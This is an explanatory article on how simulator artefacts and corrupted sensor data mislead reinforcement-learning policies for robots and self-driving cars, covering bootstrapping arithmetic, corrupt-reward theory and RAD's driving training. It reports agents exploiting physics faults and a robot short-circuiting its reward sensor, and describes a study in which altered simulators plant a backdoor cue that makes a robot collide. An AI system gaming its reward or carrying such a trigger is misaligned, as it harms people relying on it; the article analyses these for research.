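# Simulator artefacts and corrupted sensor data as misleading training signals for robots and vehicles

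## How robots learn in simulators, and what counts as an artefact

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a machine and its surroundings move and what the machine's sensors would record. Engineers train robots and self-driving vehicles in simulators because practice on real hardware is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit this parallel training with breakthroughs in walking, agile flight and object handling. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the machine tries different actions, a script scores the results, and a learning program adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise its score.

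Simulators only approximate the world, and in some situations they compute images, distances or motions that no real machine could record. The learning program has nothing to check these data against, so it trains on them as if they were correct. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving policy in street scenes rebuilt from recordings. It stops a simulated drive whenever the car crashes or strays far from the recorded route because, according to the paper, the sensor data typically become noisy from then on and harm the training.

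### One step of training

NVIDIA's report *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes the training cycle in the company's framework for robot learning. The cycle begins with the policy, the learned function that turns sensor data into actions. For a legged robot, an action may be a set of target angles for the joints. The framework clips or rescales the action and passes it to the physics engine, the part of the simulator that moves solid bodies. The engine works in short substeps. In each one, it computes the forces from motors, gravity and contacts and moves every body a little. A substep lasts 2 ms in two of the robot-arm benchmarks examined in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and 4 ms in another, and one action spans tens of substeps.

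The simulator produces sensor data from the positions the physics engine computes. Joint angles and contact forces come straight from the engine, and a renderer draws what each camera would record. For lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces, a ray caster traces straight lines from the sensor and finds where each one meets a surface. A real rotating scanner takes its measurements one after another, so movement during a scan distorts the result. Isaac Lab's ray caster computes all the rays of a scan for a single instant, so its scans lack this distortion.

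Then a script checks whether the attempt, or episode, has ended, computes the reward for the step, resets any finished simulation to a new starting state, and then assembles the data for the next action. As a result, when an episode ends, the reward and the end-of-episode flag describe the old attempt, but the sensor data returned with them belong to the new one. Isaac Lab redraws the camera images after this reset only if the user has turned that option on. The *Known Issues* page of Isaac Lab's documentation lists camera images, lidar points and contact readings among the data that stay out of date after a reset. Sensor data that still show an earlier state are called stale frames.

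### The basic terms, on one short drive

Suppose a simulated car drives down a street with a van parked in its lane, and the policy picks a steering angle and a speed twice a second. The observation is the sensor data the policy receives each time, here the camera images and the car's speed. The simulator holds the full state of the scene, including the exact position of the van and of anything hidden behind it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines an observation as a partial description of the state.

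A script gives the car 1 point for every half-second of progress and deducts 50 for hitting anything. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode, with later rewards discounted. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a crash 20 steps (ten seconds) ahead lowers the current return by about 41 points instead of 50.

The value function is a learned estimate of the return still to come. It should be low when the car is close behind the van at full speed and higher once the car has pulled out. Most methods correct this estimate by bootstrapping instead of waiting for the end of each drive. They add the reward for the current half-second to the discounted value estimate for the next observation, then move the current estimate towards that sum. A false image at the next step can therefore distort the current estimate.

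Episodes end in two ways. If the car hits the van, that is termination, and there is no further return. If a 60-second limit runs out while the car is driving on past the van, that is truncation, because the simulation stops although return was still to come. Gymnasium is a common programming interface between simulators and learning code. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in its documentation by the Farama Foundation, states that learning code should bootstrap after truncation but not after termination. It also counts a robot going out of bounds as truncation.

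People often mishandle the difference between termination and truncation. Older versions of the interface reported both with a single "done" flag. When the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on a standard learning algorithm in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly, according to its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The distinction affects what a policy learns. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested it in a small grid world with two goals. An agent that kept bootstrapping when time ran out learned to always head for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy when no limit applies.

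After either kind of ending, the simulator resets to a new starting state. The car may be standing at the top of another street, or already moving at a chosen speed. Real machines cannot jump between states this way. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that resets with exact positions and preset velocities can give a policy a mix of states unlike anything it meets in use.

### What makes something an artefact

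A simulator artefact is a feature of simulated data or motion that comes from how the simulator computes and has no counterpart in the world being simulated. Zhou and colleagues found a clear example in a task where a robot arm places a can in a basket. After the arm had released the can inside the basket, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one 4 ms substep, with no part of the robot touching it. PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, had calculated a deep overlap between the can and the basket wall where none existed, and had then pushed the two apart. The cause was a fixed numerical threshold in the collision code. When Zhou and colleagues reran 20 such false contacts through that code with the much smaller threshold of a later version, all 20 disappeared.

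The threshold doesn't describe anything in the world, so a programmer couldn't set it by measuring a real can or basket. As a rough test, an effect probably came from the computation if it vanishes when someone changes a tolerance, a substep length or another setting with no physical meaning.

An artefact becomes a misleading training signal when it produces an observation, a reward or an end-of-episode flag that moves the policy towards behaviour that does not work outside the simulator. Showing that this happens takes more evidence than showing that the artefact exists. Zhou and colleagues tested finished policies and did not train any on the faulty contacts, so their results show that artefacts can spoil test scores but not whether they affect learning. Artefacts do not always change the scores, either. On five container tasks, one policy succeeded in 19 episodes that contained an artefact.

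Realistic sensor noise can look much like an artefact, but it belongs in the training data. Aljalbout and colleagues trace real noise to heat, interference from the surroundings and the rounding of readings, and report that depth cameras lose data in regular patterns where one object's edge meets a more distant background. A policy has to cope with all of this on the real machine, so developers add noise to simulated sensors. Filtering it out would leave the policy worse prepared. Isaac Lab lets users add noise and drift to its simulated motion sensor to imitate a real device. The same sensor can also produce unintended noise when the physics runs at a low rate, because the framework calculates acceleration from differences between successive readings. This noise is an artefact of the substep length, though on a plot it might be hard to tell apart from the noise that users add.

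The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap and write it, for a policy π, as

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected return. They keep it apart from the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real environment. Much of the reality gap is ordinary inaccuracy. If a simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6 and the real one 0.5, the simulated robot still moves as it would on some real floor. No real basket throws a can at 22 m/s.

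Artefacts do belong to the reality gap in a broad sense, and Aljalbout and colleagues list spurious internal forces and unstable grasps among the results of simplified contact models. But their formula for the part of the gap that concerns motion can miss an artefact entirely. It reads

G = E over (s, a) from the real world of D( T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a) ),

where T gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. The average runs over states and actions that occur in reality. Real solids never overlap, so whatever a simulator does with interpenetration, the overlap of two simulated solid bodies, adds nothing to G. The policy may train on it all the same.

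A badly written reward is a different kind of fault, because it produces strange behaviour even when the simulator computes everything correctly. If the script rewards the car for each metre driven, the policy may learn to circle a roundabout forever, and a real car trained on that reward would circle too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from earlier work on driving and found near-universal flaws. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, draws a related distinction between systems that game a training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment. Behaviour that exploits an artefact mostly falls into the second group.

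An artefact is harder to distinguish from a badly written reward when it acts through the reward. *ICSFuzz* (2024) reports that the collision detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, fails to register some crashes. A car that has one of these crashes receives no penalty, even though the reward script is correct, and improving the script would not help if it still relied on the same detector.

### Why unusual states matter

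An unusual state is one the simulator wasn't built or fitted to handle, such as two overlapping bodies or a camera viewpoint far from every recorded one. Training by trial and error can reach such states early and often. If training starts from scratch, the first actions are close to random, so a car hits kerbs and walls, a legged robot falls over, a gripper pushes into the table, and each failure brings another reset. The developers of Isaac Lab report that the harm from outdated values after a reset depends on how often episodes end, and that it becomes less critical once learning succeeds and failures grow rarer. They base this on their experience with its predecessor, Isaac Gym, and give no measurements.

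A policy that gets past this stage can still end up in unusual states for another reason. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely, whether the score came from skill or from an error in the simulator. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish whose simulator used a simple model of water that could not distinguish a large, slow stroke from a small, fast flutter. An unconstrained policy settled on the flutter, which was well outside the moderate movements used to fit the model and which the real motor did not reproduce. The authors suspect that policies on other robots will also exploit whatever a simulator cannot distinguish, but they say their experiments do not prove it.

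Developers also have little real data to check these states against. *Isaac Lab* gives high-speed collisions and hardware malfunctions as reasons to simulate, since they are dangerous and hard to reproduce, and notes that real recordings lean towards normal conditions. That leaves few real crashes to compare with the simulated ones. Simulators are therefore plausibly least tested in the states where early training spends much of its time, but this is an inference from how people build and fit them, and a systematic count of errors by type of state would be better evidence. Artefacts can also appear in ordinary states, as they did when the can was in the basket where it was supposed to be.

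### Four kinds of simulator

How a simulator goes wrong depends on where its data come from. One system can combine the four kinds of simulator below. Isaac Lab, for example, combines a rigid-body engine with a renderer that can also display scenes rebuilt from recordings.

- Simulators rebuilt from recordings turn footage of a real place into a scene that a camera can move through, often by 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), which represents the scene as many small coloured ellipsoids; their images can degrade when the camera leaves the recorded route.
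- Game-engine simulators such as CARLA draw worlds that designers have modelled by hand or by script, and their virtual sensors can miss events, as when the collision detector overlooks a crash.
- Rigid-body physics engines such as PhysX compute contact between solid bodies, and they can report an overlap that does not exist or correct one so abruptly that objects fly apart.
- Learned simulators, or world models, are neural networks that predict the next state or image and run on their own predictions, and they can fail to predict events that their training data lack. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), networks trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking without a single fall ended at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes in a fall; the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator.

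## How an artefact enters the learning update

An artefact from any of the four kinds of simulator can enter the learning update by four routes. A false observation distorts a value estimate. A false reward or a missing penalty distorts the return. False motion produces reward for actions that no real machine could carry out. An artefact that merely correlates with success or failure can become a cue that the policy relies on. Developers need to know which route an artefact takes, because a learning method that handles false images well may not help with false motion.

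### A crash that looks like clear road

A small driving example illustrates the false-observation route with numbers. A car on clear road earns 2 points per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so the value of clear road is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

The car is approaching a queue of traffic. If it waits, it earns nothing for ten steps and then has clear road again. If it drives into the queue, it loses 10 points and then remains stuck, earning nothing, so the true return of the crash is −10. But the crash pushes the simulated camera inside the vehicle in front. Many renderers do not draw surfaces seen from the inside, so the image shows the clear road beyond.

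One-step bootstrapping produces these scores:

- crashing: −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8
- waiting: 0.9¹⁰ × 20 = 6.97

The update makes crashing more likely than waiting because a single false image changed −10 to 8. The reward and the car's position in the physics engine were both correct.

The score does not stay at 8, because the stuck car goes on producing false images. Each of them gives a target of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 for "clear road", where a real clear road gives 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, and so drags the estimate down. If a share p of all clear-road images come from stuck cars, and the network cannot tell them from real ones, the estimate settles where

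V = 2(1 − p) + 0.9V, which gives V = 20(1 − p).

Crashing then scores −10 + 0.9 × 20(1 − p) = 8 − 18p, and waiting scores 6.97(1 − p). Crashing scores higher only when p is below about 9%.

The share p can easily stay under 9%. If a car drives 200 steps on clear road, crashes, and sits stuck for 15 steps before the simulator resets it, p is about 7%. If it sits there for 100 steps, p is a third. So in this example a wreck that disappears quickly misleads the learner more than one that stays, provided the code treats the reset as truncation and keeps bootstrapping. The share also depends on the policy. Frequent crashes raise p and make crashing less attractive, but once crashes become rare, p falls and crashing becomes attractive again. Training might therefore swing back and forth, though this is a prediction from the arithmetic that an experiment would need to confirm.

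The error persists above 9%. At p = 20%, the crash still scores 4.4, more than the 0 points for parking at the roadside forever, and the estimate for real clear road has dropped from 20 to 16.

### What full returns change

A method that learns from full returns adds up the rewards the car collects after the crash, which are −10 and then zeros, so it scores the crash at −10 whatever the camera shows. *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, states that such methods may be harmed less when an observation leaves out something that matters for the future, because they do not update one estimate from another.

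Many methods fall between these extremes. They add up real rewards for n steps and then bootstrap. If the estimate for clear road stays at 20, the crash scores

−10 + 0.9ⁿ × 20.

With n = 2 this is 6.2, already worse than waiting. With n = 5 it is 1.8, and with n = 10 it is −3.0. Another common approach averages over all values of n, with a setting λ between 0 (pure one-step bootstrapping) and 1 (full returns). At λ = 0.95 the crash scores about −3.8, which is low enough to rule out crashing in this example but still 6 points too high.

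The theory behind this contrast comes from Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, who studied what happens when different hidden states produce the same observation. With full returns, the value of an observation o is

V(o) = Σ Pr(s | o) × V(s),

an average of the true values of the hidden states s behind it. One-step bootstrapping instead computes the values of a blended world, in which every observation leads onward as the average of its hidden states would. In the blended world a car that has just crashed has a good chance of driving on, because most cars that see clear road do. The weights Pr(s | o) depend on how often the policy visits each state, just as p does in the crash example.

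Allen and colleagues prove that the two estimates agree whenever the observation contains everything needed to predict the future, and almost always differ in a broad class of cases where it does not. They treat a difference as a sign of missing information and train networks to reduce the difference by remembering earlier observations. A policy with memory could in principle retain the impact and give less weight to the clear road that follows. Their experiments covered general problems with hidden information, not simulator artefacts.

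Full returns only partly correct for false images. They give the crash its correct score, but the value of the clear-road image is still 20(1 − p), because it averages over stuck and moving cars. They also require the episode to continue after the crash. If the simulator truncates the drive right after the crash, code that follows the usual advice will add the value estimate for the last observation, and the "full" return becomes −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8 again. The same can happen under Gymnasium's rules when a robot goes out of bounds. If the code treats the crash as termination, it adds no estimate, and the crash scores −10 under either method.

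### False rewards and missed penalties

Using full returns doesn't correct a wrong reward, because the wrong number is still added to the total. If a collision detector misses three crashes in ten, a penalty of 10 points counts as 7 on average. Random misses weaken the penalty for every crash, but the same average may hide a detector that always misses a certain kind of contact. That kind then carries no penalty, and a policy that tries many ways of driving can find it.

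Some recent work replaces the perfect detector with a probabilistic one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies tasks in which the reward depends on a sequence of events, with 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a dead end and 0 while the task is unfinished. A noisy sensor reports the events, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that each one really happened. Suppose a detector registers 90% of crashes, gives a false alarm in 1% of crash-free steps, and crashes occur in 2% of steps. The probability that an alarm means a crash is then

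0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 65%.

The calculation relies on error rates that fit the specific situation. An overall detection rate of 90% is of little use if the detector catches every frontal crash but misses every scrape along the side.

Artefacts can also cause false penalties. The can that PhysX threw out of the basket counted as a failure, although the policy had placed it correctly. Zhou and colleagues counted such cases for LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video together with its actions. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of its 44 failures contained an artefact. Some of those episodes would have failed anyway. When they replayed the affected episodes with a limit on how fast the engine could push the object out, the overall success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. These are test results, but many developers also train on a success check of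 this kind. A learner rewarded by this check would receive the failure score for some correct placements.

The same fault had already affected which scenes the benchmark used. The benchmark first runs a scripted demonstration in each scene and skips the scene if the demonstration fails. In the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and 16 of the failed demonstrations contained an artefact. If developers collect training demonstrations with the same filter, the scenes most prone to the artefact will be missing from the data, even though the demonstrator was not to blame.

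### Corrupt rewards as a formal problem

Random noise in a reward does little lasting harm, because it averages out over many visits. An error tied to a particular state comes back on every visit. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this into a formal model, the corrupt-reward decision process. It consists of

- a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a set of rewards between 0 and 1
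- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- a true reward for each state
- a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in a state into the observed one.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, R_observed(s) = C_s(R_true(s)), where C_s is the corruption applied to the reward in state s. The learner receives only R_observed, but its performance is measured by R_true. Its regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy that knows the environment. In their standard example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C maps every true reward to 1 in that state and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. The model covers more than simulator artefacts, since Everitt and colleagues also count badly written rewards as corruption.

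An optimiser searches for the highest observed reward, which can lead it to a state where the sensor reads too high. If errors were scattered at random, a good policy would seldom encounter them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also cannot check the reading, because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, where the sensor is wrong. For example, if the sensor wrongly gives a reward of 1 in the shower, more visits only reinforce that estimate.

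Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can solve the problem without further assumptions. For any true reward function R and corruption C, there is another world with true reward 1 − R and a corruption that yields exactly the same observations. A policy must act identically in both worlds, and over t steps its true rewards in the two add up to t. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. More training time does not help, so a developer needs outside knowledge about where the rewards are reliable.

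Limited outside knowledge isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which only a few states are corrupt, the learner can reach and stay in any state, and high-reward states are plentiful. A learner that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of states the designers have not verified. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. A more careful learner, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, does just as badly because it can't distinguish corrupt states from sound ones using its data.

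They prove that two remedies work under stated conditions. One, which they call decoupled feedback, lets the learner receive information about a state's reward while it is in a different state. The proof assumes that at most q states are corrupt and that the learner can travel between all states. If the learner can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be sound or from more than 2q different states, it can learn the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. A majority vote among more than 2q reports is always right because at most q of them can be wrong.

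A driving simulator could offer something similar. Besides reading the collision sensor, a script could check whether the vehicles' exact outlines overlap, or rerun a suspicious drive in another physics engine. This goes beyond what Everitt and colleagues prove. The extra checks would help only if they did not share the sensor's fault, because three scripts that read the same faulty collision report provide no more evidence than one.

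The other remedy is quantilisation. The learner explores all states, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. If at most q of the states in the set S are corrupt, and the assumptions about reachability and plentiful reward hold, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). The average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. The learner accepts slightly less observed reward so that it is unlikely to land on one of the few corrupt states.

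Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward was 1 and the true reward was 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. They ran each learner 100 times for a million steps. With four good tiles, standard Q-learning, which updates its value estimates using the estimated value of the best next action, averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. A quantilising learner with δ = 0.8 had almost the same observed reward but averaged 0.77 in true reward, with wide variation between runs. With only one good tile, far fewer than the theorem assumes, the quantilising learner's true reward at the same δ was 0.05.

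The version that can stay in one chosen state is of little use for a moving car. Everitt and colleagues define a more general version but call it impractical because it would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy. Their whole analysis also assumes that the learner always knows which state it is in, and they leave corrupted state signals as an open question. The theory therefore covers a missed crash penalty but not the false image of clear road.

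### Motion that no machine could make

In the crash example, the car was stuck and only the image was wrong. Suppose instead that the physics engine resolves the overlap between the two vehicles by pushing the car out on the far side of the queue, onto road that is actually clear. The car still loses 10 points for the crash, but it now earns 2 points for every step afterwards. Its return is −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8, the same score as before. This time full returns also give 8, and the images and rewards are correct for what happened in the simulation. Crashing is better than waiting in this simulation, so every sound learning method should learn to crash.

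False motion is therefore harder to detect than a false image using only the training data. Comparing one-step and full-return estimates, as Allen and colleagues do, would show nothing unusual. Detecting false motion requires comparing it with the real world or with what physics allows.

Agents trained in simulation do exploit such faults. Dharna and colleagues cite a hide-and-seek game in which the players learned to exploit faults in the physics engine and "surf" on top of boxes. Navigation policies have exploited simulators that let a robot slide along a wall it has hit. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a legged robot for reinforcement learning research, reports that in early experiments a policy found a behaviour that earned a high reward in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce. The paper's explanation is that policies can exploit imperfect models of motion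 or contact. The imperfection could be a true artefact or an ordinary inaccuracy, such as the wrong friction, and the outcome on the robot is much the same either way.

A reward function can reinforce an exploit even if none of its terms refer to it. If a script rewards progress along the street and a simulated collision throws the car forwards, the metres gained that way are rewarded like any others. A rule against one known exploit may not prevent the next, whereas correcting the simulated motion removes the incentive for the behaviour.

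### Artefacts as cues

An artefact can also mislead training even when every score is correct. The policy and the value function are networks that take the whole observation as input, and training strengthens whatever features help to predict the score. If an artefact regularly appears before success or failure, it is as useful for prediction as a real feature of the scene, and often easier to detect.

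In a street scene rebuilt from recordings, the image can blur as the car leaves the recorded route. If drifting off the route usually ends badly in training, blur predicts a low return. The policy can learn to steer back when the image blurs, and it will drive well in simulation. A real camera's image doesn't blur when the car drifts, so the real car loses the cue to steer back. The value estimates are accurate for the simulator, and bootstrapping would give the same estimates as full returns. The fault appears only when the blur is missing or has another cause, such as rain on the lens.

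This account of accidental cues is plausible, but the clearest evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately planted cues. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what a malicious developer could do by altering a simulator's behaviour. Policies trained in the altered simulators learned to respond to a chosen cue with a chosen action, but otherwise performed their tasks about as well as normally trained policies. The alteration neither changed the rewards nor used any information about them. The effect appeared in simulated robot control and video games, and carried over to a real wheeled robot. At a crossing where the robot normally avoided another vehicle, the cue made it accelerate and collide.

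The experiment shows that a simulator can teach a policy to depend on a cue even if no reward is tampered with, and that this dependence can persist on hardware. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, because the policy behaves well until the cue appears. But Rathbun and colleagues designed the cue and the altered behaviour to work together, so their results don't show how often an accidental artefact becomes a cue.

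There is some indirect evidence for accidental shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that examined five suites of simulated robot tasks and found shortcut solutions, among other weaknesses. Shortcuts can also come from the design of a task, so the audit is better evidence that they occur than that artefacts cause them.

### Selection for simulator error

Training keeps whichever behaviour scores best, so it tends to select behaviours that the simulator's errors help to score well. Even if those errors are zero on average, the selected behaviour's score tends to be too high.

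Suppose policy A would earn 11 points in reality and policy B would earn 10. The simulator's estimate for each policy is off by +2 or −2, independently and with equal probability, which gives four equally likely cases.

| Simulated score of A | Simulated score of B | Winner | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | A | 13 | 11 |
| 13 | 8 | A | 13 | 11 |
| 9 | 12 | B | 12 | 10 |
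| 9 | 8 | A | 9 | 11 |

The winner's simulated score averages 11.75, although no policy can really earn more than 11. Its real score averages 10.75, because the worse policy scores higher in the simulator a quarter of the time. Running more episodes in the same simulator would not help, because the simulator's error for a given policy is the same in every run.

The expected maximum of noisy scores is at least the maximum of the expected scores. In every case the maximum is at least as high as the score of any particular policy, so its average is at least as high as the average of any policy, including the best one.

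For robot training, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the excess the simulation optimization bias. They describe a simulator by its physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and treat the real values as unknown draws from a probability distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a policy with settings θ in a simulator with parameters ξ. Training on n sampled simulators maximises the average

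Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

The bias is

b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0.

The left-hand term is the average score measured in training, and the right-hand term is the best score any policy could get over the whole distribution. Muratore and colleagues illustrate the formula with a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The task is to set the spring, without knowing the planet, so that the flight is as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, they estimate the bias at about 0.9 m of extra height. They also show that the expected bias never grows as the number of sampled simulators increases.

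They then tested policies on two real machines, one balancing a ball on a plate and the other keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Most policies trained across varied simulators worked on the real machines. The result fits the theory, but the simulator's errors were ordinary errors in physical parameters. The experiment also did not establish whether the policies failed because training favoured those that benefited from these errors, or simply because the single simulator had the wrong values.

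Reinforcement learning selects far more intensively than a choice between two finished policies does. It repeatedly adjusts thousands or millions of network weights, each time favouring whatever scored well in the last batch. Q-learning also takes a maximum within each update, when it bootstraps from the next action with the highest estimated value, so the same bias can enter at every step. The learned simulators for legged robots almost never predicted a fall, and policies trained in them ended up in the region where *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* found that the simulator erred in their favour.

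The formula also misses artefacts that all the sampled simulators share. It measures how far a policy has adapted to the particular simulators in the sample, and it assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution. The false gain from a shared artefact appears in both terms and cancels out, so the bias can shrink towards zero while the policy still depends on motion that cannot happen. In a stress test by Zhou and colleagues, PhysX threw the can out of the basket from 91% of 300 resting positions. When they made the can ten times heavier, it did so from 90%, so a policy trained across cans of different weights would have met the same false motion in nearly all of them.

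## Driving scenes rebuilt from recordings

In driving scenes rebuilt from recordings, most artefacts are false images. RAD, for example, moves its car with a simple steering formula rather than a physics engine, whose errors could throw the car across the road. Its images are less reliable away from the recorded route, but developers accept this because the images look real. Gao and colleagues chose rebuilt scenes because they think game engines fail to produce realistic sensor data.

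### How Gaussian splatting rebuilds a street

3DGS begins with recorded images, the camera position for each one, and a rough cloud of points on the scene's surfaces, often from lidar. The program places an ellipsoid at each point. Each ellipsoid has a position, three axis lengths, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. The colour can vary with the viewing direction, which lets the program imitate reflections.

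The program then renders the scene from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts all these numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It also splits or copies ellipsoids where the picture needs more detail, and deletes those that contribute little. *CARLA-GS* (Huang, Ma and Ke, 2026) runs 50,000 rounds of this for each scene. A scene with 100 frames from three cameras takes about two hours on one graphics card.

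To colour a pixel, the renderer sorts the ellipsoids that cover it from near to far and computes

C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ Tᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁).

Here cᵢ is the colour of ellipsoid i, αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, and Tᵢ is the share of light that the nearer ellipsoids let through. Suppose a pixel covers a red ellipsoid with opacity 0.6, a grey one behind it with opacity 0.5, and a solid white one at the back. Red contributes 0.6 of the colour, grey 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and white the remaining 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2.

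The fit minimises the total difference between renderings and recordings:

L = Σ over recorded views v of d(rendered image v, recorded image v).

This sum includes only viewpoints that a camera occupied, so a bad image from any other viewpoint does not increase the error. Suppose only one recorded image shows a patch of grey wall 20 m away. A grey ellipsoid on the wall reproduces the patch, but so does a smaller one hanging in the air 3 m from the camera, and both give the same error. If the simulated camera then moves 2 m to the side, the patch on the wall shifts by about 6 degrees and the one in the air by about 34 degrees, so the one in the air now covers a different part of the scene. An ellipsoid's colour from a new direction is also unchecked, because it is a guess based on the recorded colours.

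Images from other angles would rule out the hanging ellipsoid, but a car records few. *ConFixGS* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes typical driving data as sparse views along a forward-moving route, with little overlap and many hidden surfaces.

Accurate images don't guarantee accurate shapes either. When Huang and colleagues added terms to the fit that favour flat, smooth surfaces, the average error in surface direction fell from 0.68 to 0.35. The images became slightly less accurate, with PSNR (a pixel-accuracy score in decibels, where higher is better) dropping from 29.7 to 29.0.

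### What the camera shows off the route

Stray ellipsoids appear as floating blobs in the rebuilt scene. Tearing is also common, and Huang and colleagues report it on nearby vehicles that the recording covered poorly. A door panel that looks unbroken from the recorded angle splits into separate patches when viewed from a new one.

Other vehicles can be missing the side that faced away from the camera. Street Gaussians, which several newer systems build on, stores each moving vehicle as its own set of ellipsoids so that a user can move it along a new path. If the recording car followed a van for the whole clip, the images show the van's back and perhaps part of one side. When the simulated van turns across the road, the camera faces a side that no image covers. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows missing and distorted surfaces in situations like this.

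Staying close to the recorded route does not prevent all of these faults. If the simulated car brakes where the human driver did not, the replayed traffic keeps moving as recorded, so the simulator may have to render vehicles from distances and angles that the recording lacks. Gao and colleagues report that their own scenes are weak for unobserved views, low light and pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk.

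### How RAD trains its policy

RAD's training has three stages, and only the last uses rebuilt scenes. Networks first learn to locate lanes, traffic signals and other road users in labelled camera images. The policy then learns to imitate human drivers from 2,000 hours of recorded driving. For the last stage, Gao and colleagues picked 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each as a separate scene. They trained in 3,968 of these scenes and kept 337 for testing.

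In the last stage, 32 simulations run in parallel, each in a randomly chosen scene. Every half-second the policy chooses one of 61 sideways shifts, up to 0.75 m either way, and one of 61 forward distances, up to 15 m. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car. Training alternates between reinforcement learning on these drives and further imitation of human drivers, at a ratio of four steps to one. The networks that locate lanes and vehicles stay frozen, so rendering errors cannot alter them. Those errors can still make the networks' outputs wrong, and the policy learns from those outputs.

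Four events carry a penalty:

- the box around the car overlaps the box around a moving road user
- the box around the car overlaps the ellipsoids of a static obstacle
- the car is more than 2.0 m from the nearest point on the human driver's route
- the car's heading differs from the human driver's by more than 40°.

There is no reward for progress. Each event ends the drive at once, so a drive normally returns either zero or one discounted penalty.

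The check for static obstacles uses the same ellipsoids that make up the picture, so a stray ellipsoid above the road could count as an obstacle and trigger a false penalty. Gao and colleagues give no figures on false collisions, so this is only a possibility.

A crash usually results from several earlier actions, so RAD spreads each penalty back over the preceding steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 0.95, as in the earlier crash example. RAD also trains steering and speed separately, using penalties for collisions with moving road users to train speed and penalties for the other three events to train steering.

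Because penalties are rare, Gao and colleagues add a training term that applies each one to a whole group of actions. After a collision with a vehicle ahead, for example, the term shifts probability from all faster actions to all slower ones.

### RAD's stopping rule and its evidence

Gao and colleagues say they end these drives because the simulator then "typically generates noisy sensor data". This is plausible, because a crash can leave the camera inside another vehicle. They report that the noise harms learning, but they do not measure it or train a version without the rule, so their experiments don't test the claim.

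The rule may not keep out every bad image either. The paper's update formula adds the value estimate for the next observation at every step, including the last. The code drops that last estimate if it treats these events as termination, but if it treats them as truncation, one image from after the event enters the update for every crash.

The 2 m limit also prevents the policy from practising a complete lane change that the human driver did not make, because traffic lanes are usually at least 3 m wide.

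RAD's policy collided in 8.9% of the 337 test scenes (about 30), compared with 27.0% (about 91) for VADv2, the best of three policies trained only by imitation. It broke the position or heading limit in 6.3% of scenes, compared with 24.3% for VADv2. However, all the tests took place in rebuilt scenes, and the paper reports no drives on a real car. A policy that relied on rendering errors as cues could have scored just as well.

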